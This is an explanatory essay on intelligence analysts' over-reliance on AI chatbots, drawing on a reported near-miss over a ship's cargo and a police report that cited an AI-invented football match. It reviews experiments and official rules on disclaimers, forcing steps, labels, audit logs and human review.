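| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst finds the line of the manifest that supports the answer |
| The analyst accepts the answer | A specialist judges whether those items fit a weapons programme |
| AI writes the standard report | The analyst labels the AI's contribution and separates the evidence from the conclusion |
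| The report leaves the unit | A reviewer opens the underlying intelligence |
| Commanders start planning | Planners ask for a second source that does not depend on the first |
| Forces prepare to board | Officials examine the report in detail, as they did here |

The first check might have taken the analyst a few minutes, but aircraft were already in the air by the time of the last one. It is unclear from the press accounts whether anyone attempted the earlier checks. A reviewer may have read the report before its release and found nothing wrong, which would be unsurprising if they saw only the finished text.

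The episode was arguably a success, because officials examined the evidence before they acted. However, The Maritime Executive adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before, and that the services have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they identify and select targets. The case also cannot show how often such checks succeed, because errors that nobody catches are not reported as near misses.

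### What remains uncertain, and who is looking into it

All four of CNN's sources are anonymous. The Straits Times notes that CNN did not specify the ship's cargo or destination. It is not known whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The answer determines whether the error could affect one office or everyone with access to the same system.

Accounts also differ on the analyst's unit. Schuler places the analyst in Special Operations Command, while Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) specifies Special Operations Command Pacific. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) traces the intelligence about the manifest to the Hawaii-based Pacific command but does not place the analyst there.

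The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered that AI had generated the report. According to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and officials discovered that AI had generated it. The Jerusalem Post's version looks like a misreading, and it would change the lesson of the story by crediting the analyst with the check that worked.

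The Pentagon has not confirmed the story. An official told Europa Press that the Pentagon would not discuss specific intelligence reports or alleged operational plans. The official added that the department remained committed to verifying all intelligence rigorously and integrating new technology responsibly.

Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they want the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access, and to know whether other serious failures have gone undisclosed. They also cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike at Minab, in Iran. That would be a different way for one error to spread, because an outdated entry in a shared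 database can mislead everyone who uses it.

The senators wrote that tradecraft standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No service has met that standard for human errors. A more realistic aim is to limit how far an error can spread before someone notices it.

On 29 October, two House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, cited the same near miss in a letter about President Trump's use of chatbots. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that they requested a briefing by 11 November. It is unclear whether either request has led to an inquiry.

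The Pentagon may also lack the staff to write common rules. In February 2026, shortly before the ship incident, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

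### An invented football match

West Midlands Police, a British force, made a similar mistake in autumn 2025 with a claim that was much easier to check. The force assessed the risks of a Europa League match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On its advice, a local safety group barred Maccabi's supporters from the match, which took place on 6 November. The police report justifying the ban referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

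In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee in a letter that the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He had previously told the committee that it came from a Google search. The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* (2026) describes the match only as "allegedly" the result of an AI hallucination.

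Reviewers could have caught this error by checking the clubs' past fixtures, which are public. But a claim about a past match looks like background, and reviewers tend to spend their time on the conclusion. According to Guildford, the force's leaders did not learn where the claim had come from until about three months after the ban. If an organisation does not record which statements came from a model, it may struggle to find the cause of an error it already knows about.

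The force had also relied on an account of disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in 2024, which Dutch police disputed, and the chief inspector of constabulary found that confirmation bias had influenced its assessment. The ban might well have gone ahead without the invented match. If so, Copilot added false evidence to a case that the police already found convincing, and people are least likely to check evidence for something they already believe.

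Guildford stepped down after a "damning" report on the force's handling of the match (Wood, 2026, *Police chief who presided over Maccabi-Villa scandal walked away from job*). On 26 August 2026, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), the police watchdog for England and Wales, announced that it was investigating the conduct of Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. Its investigators had by then examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. They found indications that some personnel may have behaved in a way that could justify disciplinary proceedings, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ex UK police chief investigated for gross misconduct*, but this is not a finding that anyone did.

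### When copies look like confirmation

Once a false claim is in an official report, other people can repeat it. Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when several reports appear to confirm one another but all rely on the same source.

A simple calculation shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a planner gives a 1% chance that a ship is carrying nuclear components, and that a report saying so is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. One report should raise the planner's estimate to about 9%. Three independent reports should raise it to about 91%:

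(0.01 × 10³) / (0.01 × 10³ + 0.99) = 0.91

If the second and third reports only repeat the first, the estimate should stay at 9%. A planner who does not know they are repeats will treat a weak suspicion as near certainty, even though no one has lied or reasoned badly about the reports they could see.

Newspapers, shipping websites, senators and members of the House have all described the ship case, but their accounts go back to CNN's four sources. A reader who counted ten articles as ten confirmations would be making the same mistake as the planner.

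Language models create a new way for circular reporting to happen. If a false report enters the document store that an agency's model searches, the next analyst who asks about the ship may get the same claim back, with a reference to an official document. The analyst opens the document, finds the claim there, and concludes that the answer is sound. To stop this, the agency would have to withdraw the original report from the store and trace every later report that used it. No account suggests that this happened in the ship case.

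Models also make it easy to ask the same question thousands of times, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a service has a model read 10,000 manifests, one of which lists nuclear components. The model flags that one, but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It is right about 99.9% of the manifests, yet ten of its 11 alarms are false. Alarming findings are also the most likely to be passed on quickly, because no officer wants to be responsible for holding back a report of nuclear smuggling.

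### Pfaff's argument about framing

So far, the damage has come from a false statement that one person accepted. In June 2026 Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University described a less visible way for a model to mislead a whole service. It has four steps:

1. Earlier technology, such as better sensors and faster computers, changed the material that analysts worked with, but people still did the reasoning.
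2. A generative model takes part in the reasoning itself, because it suggests hypotheses, summarises evidence and builds explanations.
3. It often does so before the analyst has reached any conclusion, and so affects how the analyst frames the problem and which options seem worth considering.
4. Colleagues influence one another in this way too, but a model can do it repeatedly, consistently and on a far larger scale.

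Pfaff concludes that models may push analysts towards the most common interpretations, although their professional standards value dissent.

Suppose ten analysts separately ask a model why a state has massed troops near a neighbour's border, and it gives each of them the same three possibilities: an exercise, coercion or invasion. The analysts weigh the evidence carefully and disagree about the answer, which their manager takes as a sign of healthy debate. But none of the ten has considered that the government may fear a mutiny and want those brigades far from the capital. A fact-check would not reveal this omission, because nothing in the ten reports is false.

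Pfaff argues this without offering measurements. She also holds that AI cannot think, which many people would dispute, but her argument does not depend on that claim. A printed checklist cannot think, yet it can lead everyone who uses it to overlook the same thing.

An interpretation is usually common because it is often right. If most troop build-ups turn out to be exercises, a model that steers analysts towards that reading will often make them more accurate. But an intelligence service exists partly to notice the exceptions, and a small gain in accuracy on routine questions might not make up for missing one invasion.

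Analysts in intelligence agencies made the same errors as one another long before they had language models, as in the American agencies' 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. Analysts who share a model should therefore be compared with ordinary groups of analysts, who already share training, managers and sources, rather than with ten independent analysts.

### Does AI make people's work more alike?

Experiments on writing and ideas give Pfaff some support. In an experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024, nearly 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative on average, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories also resembled one another more than the stories people wrote without AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues similarly found that their consultants' product ideas were better with GPT-4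 but less varied.

The study by Choi and colleagues is closer to analysts' work. The two policy experts who listed topics without a model had only eight in common, so each noticed much that the other missed. The two who saw GPT-4's suggestions took most of their topics from those suggestions, which left out policing and surveillance. This is what we would expect from Pfaff's argument, but a study with two people in each group can only illustrate the effect.

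Schoenegger and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent evidence that their forecasting assistants made the crowd less accurate by making its predictions more alike. Their test was weak because every participant had some kind of model, but it is one of the few to measure the effect on accuracy, which is what matters for judgement.

Xue and colleagues found that financial analysts' reports covered more topics after FactSet introduced its AI tool. This does not necessarily contradict Pfaff, because individual reports can become broader while the group considers fewer hypotheses overall. For example, five analysts working without a model might each consider two hypotheses, with six different ones across the group. If they all use a model and each considers the same four, every report is broader, but the group has lost two hypotheses. Reviewers who read one report at a time would notice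 the added breadth but not the loss.

None of these studies tested intelligence analysts, and similarity is not necessarily a fault in their work. Readers may want variety in stories, but analysts should agree when the evidence clearly shows, for example, that a missile test is coming. Similarity is harmful when many analysts make the same mistakes at the same time.

### Five analysts and one model

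Statisticians have long known that a group can be more accurate than its members if they make different mistakes. Suppose five analysts answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 70% of the time, and the service adopts the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, meaning that one analyst's mistake does not make another's more likely, the chance that at least three are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

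If five analysts are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If all five instead always adopt the answer of a model that is right 80% of the time, each analyst improves from 70% to 80%, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80% because they all make the same errors.

Real analysts would probably follow the model on some questions and not on others. In the table, each analyst is assumed to follow it on a randomly chosen share of questions and to judge the rest independently with 70% accuracy.

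| Share of questions on which each analyst follows the model | Each analyst is right | The majority is right | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 84% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 75% | 83% | 2.3% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 20% |

A little reliance on the model helps the group, because the model adds information that the analysts lack. With more reliance, each analyst keeps improving but the group gets worse. An agency that scored analysts individually would see steady improvement with each row of the table.

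The last column may matter most to a decision-maker. If the majority is wrong when the five analysts work without the model, at least one of them almost always disagrees, which gives a minister a reason to ask questions. When all five follow the model, they all agree on every wrong answer.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the analysts' errors are independent. Suppose that a deceptive source misleads all five analysts on 20% of the questions, and that each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each analyst is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is now right only about 79% of the time, slightly less often than the model. Five analysts who read the same files in the same office may well share errors in this way already.

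The result also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right 90% of the time, a service would get more right answers by following it than by taking a vote of the five independent analysts. On questions where models are that accurate, the remaining errors are still a concern because analysts who use the same model will tend to share them, but this is not a reason to prefer the unaided group.

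Using both is better still. Suppose the five analysts record their answers before they see the model's, and the service adopts the model's answer unless at least four of the five disagree with it. With an 80% model, the service is right when the model is right and at least two analysts agree with it, or when the model is wrong and at least four analysts are right:

0.8 × 0.969 + 0.2 × 0.528 = 0.88

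This 88% is higher than both the analysts' 84% and the model's 80%. With a model that is 90% accurate, the same rule gives about 92.5%. Both results assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the analysts', so the gain would shrink if one planted document could fool them all.

Relying on one model can also weaken review. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching an error, about one error in eight gets past all of them. If all three instead rely on the same model to check the report, and it misses the same half of the errors each time, half get through. An agency that uses one model to draft and check reports could therefore have several layers of review that catch no more errors than one would.

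Pfaff recommends using several models, but models from different companies may still make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when different companies had built them.

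The US military already uses some variety of AI tools, though apparently not by design. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Using different tools may help to catch errors, but because the standards of checking also differ, a report's readers cannot know how much checking it has had. An agency could measure how much protection a second tool gives by testing both tools on old questions with known answers and counting how often the second is wrong on the questions the first got wrong.

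## What reduces uncritical deference

An agency that wants its analysts to accept fewer wrong answers from a language model can change the model's interface, how analysts use the model, or the rules for their reports. Researchers have tested several changes to interfaces and working methods, mostly in short experiments on members of the public. Agencies have mostly adopted rules, and no published trial seems to show whether the rules work.

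### Warnings, highlighted doubts and hidden answers

Bo and colleagues designed their experiment on law-school questions and jars of beans to compare three safeguards. They recruited 400 Americans online, who each answered two of the law questions and estimated the contents of two jars, which held 403 chickpeas and 856 jellybeans. People answered alone, read GPT-4o's advice, then answered again, and earned a bonus for right answers. Each saw one of four versions of the advice:

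- plain advice with an explanation;
- the same advice followed by a disclaimer, which asked people to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem";
- the same advice with doubtful words highlighted, in red if the model had given them a probability below about 37% and in pink if below about 61%;
- an argument or calculation that pointed to the answer but left people to work it out.

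For the jars, advice was good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own estimate. In the table, this advice counts as accepted if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

| Version | Law: accepted good advice | Law: accepted bad advice | Law: ratio | Jars: accepted good advice | Jars: accepted bad advice | Jars: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 | 80% | 61% | 1.32 |
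| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 | 74% | 53% | 1.38 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 | 80% | 58% | 1.37 |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 | 45% | 45% | 1.01 |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the appropriate reliance ratio, and only on the law questions. Highlighting and hidden answers made people accept bad advice less often on those questions, but people seem to have accepted good advice less often too. On the jars, people who had to finish the calculation themselves accepted good and bad advice equally often, perhaps because many didn't think the calculation was worth the effort.

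The disclaimer's success is weaker evidence than it looks. The same sentence followed right and wrong answers, so it could prompt people to think again but could not help them identify the wrong ones. The improvement was also only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers made 36 comparisons with the plain version, and about two would come out as significant by chance even if no safeguard had any effect. People saw the disclaimer just four times in about ten minutes, whereas an analyst might see it thousands of times a year. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded.

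None of the versions significantly changed how many questions people got right. On the law questions, people got 36% right on their own and 46% with advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's. Less over-reliance doesn't necessarily mean more right answers here, because someone who switches from one wrong option to another counts as over-relying even though their score doesn't change. With five options and difficult questions, that must have happened often.

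The safeguards had different drawbacks. Reading the disclaimer took hardly any extra time, while hiding the answers nearly doubled the relative time people spent on the advice about the jars. Highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. It may also have confused them, since the researchers did not explain that the colours showed the model's uncertainty about a word rather than about a claim. If the model gave "missile" and "rocket" similar probabilities, its choice would be marked red even though either word would do, while a wrong date that it always repeated would look certain.

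### Explanations, links and questions

*AI Watchdog* (2026), which reviews earlier tests of safeguards against over-reliance, reports that explanations can make people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help if they let people verify the answer. In another study that *AI Watchdog* cites, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing all of it worked better. This is a further reason to doubt that hiding answers helps.

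Links to sources could make checking faster. If an analyst needs five minutes to find the relevant passage in each of 40 references, checking them all takes 200 minutes. If each link opens at the exact sentence and checking it takes 30 seconds, the total falls to 20 minutes. Trials of tools with linked references, such as the one on German soldiers, changed several features at once, so they do not show how much the links contributed. Links also don't show which reports the model left out, and a page full of references may reassure people who open none of them.

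The interface can also make people answer a question before they accept the model's work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 214 people in Britain and the United States, who reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the drafts contained planted errors. Before judging each draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the model's plan, another had to consider what would change if a step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

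The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and the group with the what-if question accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the group with no questions. The paper's abstract nevertheless says the assumptions question reduced over-reliance most effectively. A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants, reverses the order and gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy. It also reverses which tasks were hardest, so the researchers may have coded the results backwards.

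Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although the people who used it did worst. An agency that chooses safeguards by asking staff which ones they like could therefore choose badly.

### Forced pauses

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision and makes people think. Doctors used these long before language models, for example by pausing to rule out an alternative before making a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tried such steps with a simulated AI adviser.

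Researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. An AI offered a suggestion and an explanation for each meal, but it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of them. Some participants saw the AI's advice immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table covers the first half of the task, finding the ingredient to replace.

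| Condition | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
| Immediate advice | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Forcing step | 48% | 27% | 57% |

The forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but people without AI advice still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Across all the questions, the forcing steps made no significant difference. The three steps also did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than waiting half a minute. Some of the people who got immediate advice were also shown the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but this did not significantly help them.

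People relied less on wrong advice when using the designs they trusted less and found more difficult. When participants had to get both ingredients right, the forcing steps significantly helped only those who enjoy effortful thinking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles that people give language models, notes that some studies found forcing steps made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. Forced pauses can help in some settings, but an agency would need to test them before assuming that they would help its analysts.

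### Writing down a judgement first

Unlike a timer, requiring analysts to record their own judgement before they see the model's leaves something that a reviewer can read and the service can later score. It is not enough by itself. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment answered before seeing any advice, and those given plain advice still accepted more than half of the bad advice.

Suppose that a minister wants an updated assessment of a possible missile test by four in the afternoon. The analyst's day might go like this:

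1. From nine until ten, the analyst reads the most important reports in full, without a model's summary.
2. The analyst then fills in a short form, which gives a 40% chance of a test within six months, the explanations considered, the two reports that matter most, and one discovery that would change the estimate. The form locks when the analyst submits it.
3. Only now does the analyst ask the model for its estimate and evidence, in neutral terms and without mentioning the 40%.
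4. The model says 70% and cites a fuel delivery that the analyst had missed. The analyst opens the report and finds that the fuel went to a depot far from the launch site.
5. The analyst settles on 50% and writes a sentence explaining why.
6. The reviewer sees all three figures, the explanation and the fuel report before approving the assessment.

If no test takes place, the Brier scores are 0.16 for the analyst's first estimate, 0.49 for the model's estimate and 0.25 for the analyst's final one. A single question proves little, but scores from a hundred such forms would show whether the model usually improves this analyst's judgement, and on which subjects.

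The form might take ten minutes, so an analyst who asks a model 30 questions in a day would spend five hours on forms if each question required one. The service should therefore require them only for key judgements. Analysts could still enter any figure just to unlock the model, and those who have committed to a figure may defend it too stubbornly. The list of explanations matters as much as the number, because a model may narrow the hypotheses an analyst considers without changing the estimate.

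### Second models and second readers

Asking a second model is quick, and a disagreement shows the analyst where to look. Suppose two models are each right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 18 questions and make the same mistake on one. An analyst who resolves every disagreement correctly will pass on one error instead of ten. But if half of each model's errors are shared, they will disagree on only ten questions and make the same mistake on five. The analyst then has fewer disagreements to check but passes on five times as many errors, and cannot tell from the screen which case applies.

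A second person can check whether the sources support the conclusion. Comparing two models' answers does not show whether they do. The second person needs the key judgements and the original reports, and should read the reports before the model's summary of them. None of the experiments above tested this arrangement. It also takes staff time that agencies hoped the model would save.

*Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence* reports that decision-makers were more willing to trust insights from AI when non-AI sources corroborated them. It summarises a study of how to present AI's contribution to senior officials, for which CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, consulted British agencies and departments over seven months. The finding is evidence about trust rather than accuracy, but officials are right to put more trust in corroborated insights if the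 other source really is independent.

### Pfaff's five recommendations

In her article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff recommends five changes to how intelligence agencies work. She reports no tests of them, but other research is relevant to some.

| Recommendation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Separate the AI's contributions from people's, and describe the prompts | US agencies have partly adopted this, without published tests on readers |
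| Require ways to dissent, such as devil's advocacy and structured techniques | Some support for a model as devil's advocate, but ACH did not make analysts more accurate |
| Use several models together with human judgement | Averaging human and model forecasts can help, but models share many errors |
| Train analysts in the limits of AI | One firm reports promising early results, without figures |
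| Keep audit logs, validate outputs and review mistakes | Proposal only |

Analysis Group (2025), the consultancy in the fourth row, randomly assigned its own employees to review published research using AI either on their own or with training and step-by-step guidance. According to the firm's announcement, early findings suggest that guidance can improve the quality of the work as well as save time. Participants in a pilot study said they spent less effort extracting material and more reviewing it. The firm has promised a paper on the trial.

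The training in that trial was specific to one task, which may matter. The essay *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) calls for basic AI training across intelligence analysis, but Horowitz and Kahn's result on aircraft is a reason to be wary of short general courses. Safer training would give analysts drafts on their own subject with planted errors, then show them which errors they missed.

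### Labels on reports

ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires US intelligence agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security. Only the directive's rules on managing risk apply to unmodified AI tools that are free to the public and that agencies use on the same terms as the public. The labelling rule may therefore not cover an analyst who lawfully pastes public information into a free chatbot, although that chatbot can make the same mistakes as an official one.

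A separate standard applies to open-source intelligence, which draws on public and commercially available information. Pangea Research describes this standard as the only one in US intelligence written specifically for citing such material. According to Federal News Network, it covers how officers should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, already labels some of its work "machine-generated GEOINT". Its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said commanders and the president can see from the label that what they are looking at "has not been touched by human hands" (Freedberg, 2025, Breaking Defense). The agency generates the label automatically and includes the type of AI involved, according to ExecutiveGov.

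A label saying that AI produced a report suits one written entirely by machine. Most written assessments will mix a model's sentences with an analyst's, and a minister could not tell from a label on the whole report whether the model had corrected the spelling or supplied the conclusion. Once almost every report carries the label, readers will learn nothing from it. They need to know which judgements came from a model and how a person checked them, for example "the model proposed this explanation, and the analyst read all three sources". Even a precise label could do harm if readers reject a sound finding because AI produced it. Researchers could test this by giving officials the same reports under different labels, including both true and false findings.

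### Prompts and logs

Logs can help a service find out how an analyst came to accept a wrong answer, though they cannot prevent it. A saved prompt would show whether the analyst asked if a state was preparing a missile test, or assumed it was and asked why. A record of which sentences came from a model would help the service find other reports that repeat the same mistake. West Midlands Police took months to establish that the invented football match it had cited came from Copilot.

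ICD 505 requires agencies to be able to audit their AI, to do so periodically, and, as far as practicable, to keep data traceable between a system's inputs and outputs. It does not explicitly require analysts to keep every prompt, though Pfaff's proposal that they describe their prompts would in effect require this. The UK government's *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* expects analysts to record their sources clearly "to facilitate effective audit", whether or not they use AI.

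An audit needs a large enough sample. If reviewers check 60 randomly chosen statements from a model and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. Checking 300 and finding no errors would lower that limit to 1%. At five minutes each, 300 checks take 25 hours, so a service could do this once for each new model but not for each report. Logs of secret work are also sensitive, because they show what the agency wants to know.

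### Limits on delegation

In his September 2026 article, Martin divides the work that decision-makers delegate to an intelligence service into sensing (collecting information) and sense-making (processing it). An analyst who gives part of this work to a model is delegating it a second time. Martin's division suggests one possible limit on this: models could search, translate and sort freely, but a person would have to interpret the results. The two tasks overlap, however, because a model that chooses which ten of 500 reports an analyst reads has already influenced the interpretation.

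In GovCIO's *CIA’s Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, the CIA's chief AI officer, Lakshmi Raman, similarly leaves critical decisions, risk assessments and judgements of intent to people. For routine sorting, a service could instead use measured accuracy to decide what to leave to the model, as in the selective automation that Agarwal and colleagues tested.

Official guidance relies more on accountability than on prohibitions. Under ICD 505, staff remain responsible for analysis that draws on AI and must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings. The Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Hub*, which guides analysts across the British government, makes them responsible for understanding a tool's limits, validating its output and making the final judgement. Neither document sets a minimum time for checks or a minimum share of sources to open.

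The US rules may also change. In April 2026, ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 505 but stated that intelligence policies were under review to make sure they complied with "Executive direction".

### Does friction waste a good model?

Every safeguard that makes people more sceptical risks making them reject good advice, and the cost grows as models improve. The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how much. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people with immediate advice found the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions, and people with a forcing step on about 67%. The forcing steps therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost about five when it was right:

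Net effect = 19 × share of wrong advice − 5 × share of right advice

On these figures, a forcing step improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lead to nearly four fewer right answers per hundred questions. The five-point loss in accuracy when the AI is right could be due to chance, and people might respond differently to a better AI. Still, if an agency adopted a safeguard because it reduced over-reliance on a deliberately poor model in an experiment, it could easily make its analysts less accurate when they use a good one.

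This is a strong argument against putting the same friction on every answer. It is weaker against safeguards that make checking easier, because a link that opens at the right sentence helps an analyst confirm good advice as readily as catch bad advice. *Who Does What?* mentions proposals for "selective frictions", which an agency could vary by type of task. Translating a routine cable would need no extra step, while a key judgement about an invasion would need a locked first estimate and a second reader. The model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether it is right on that one judgement, and an hour's delay is worth accepting if a mistake could start a war.

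### Is the human check real?

Safeguards may also create too little friction. A rule may require a person to approve every report, but that person often has neither the time to check it nor any evidence beyond what the model supplied. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even skilled professionals may over-rely on plausible output when they lack the time or resources to evaluate it.

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours for 30 reports, or 16 minutes each. Each report has 40 references, two of which are wrong. Checking a reference takes five minutes, so the reviewer can check only three per report. If they choose at random, they have about a 15% chance of finding either error. The report will still carry their approval, which could make readers trust it more than an unchecked draft.

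Unlike telling reviewers to be careful, giving them fewer reports would change this arithmetic. So would telling them to open the three sources the key judgement depends on instead of three at random. They also need the authority to delay a report. In the case of the Chinese ship, the check that worked was done by officials who looked closely at the report and were able to call off the operation.

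A service can test whether its checks catch mistakes by planting known errors in practice reports and sending them through the normal process, with a safeguard to stop the reports from reaching decision-makers. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 errors, their approval is some evidence that a report is accurate. If they catch only three, the service should give them more time or better access to the sources, and until it does, it should not tell ministers that a person has checked the work.
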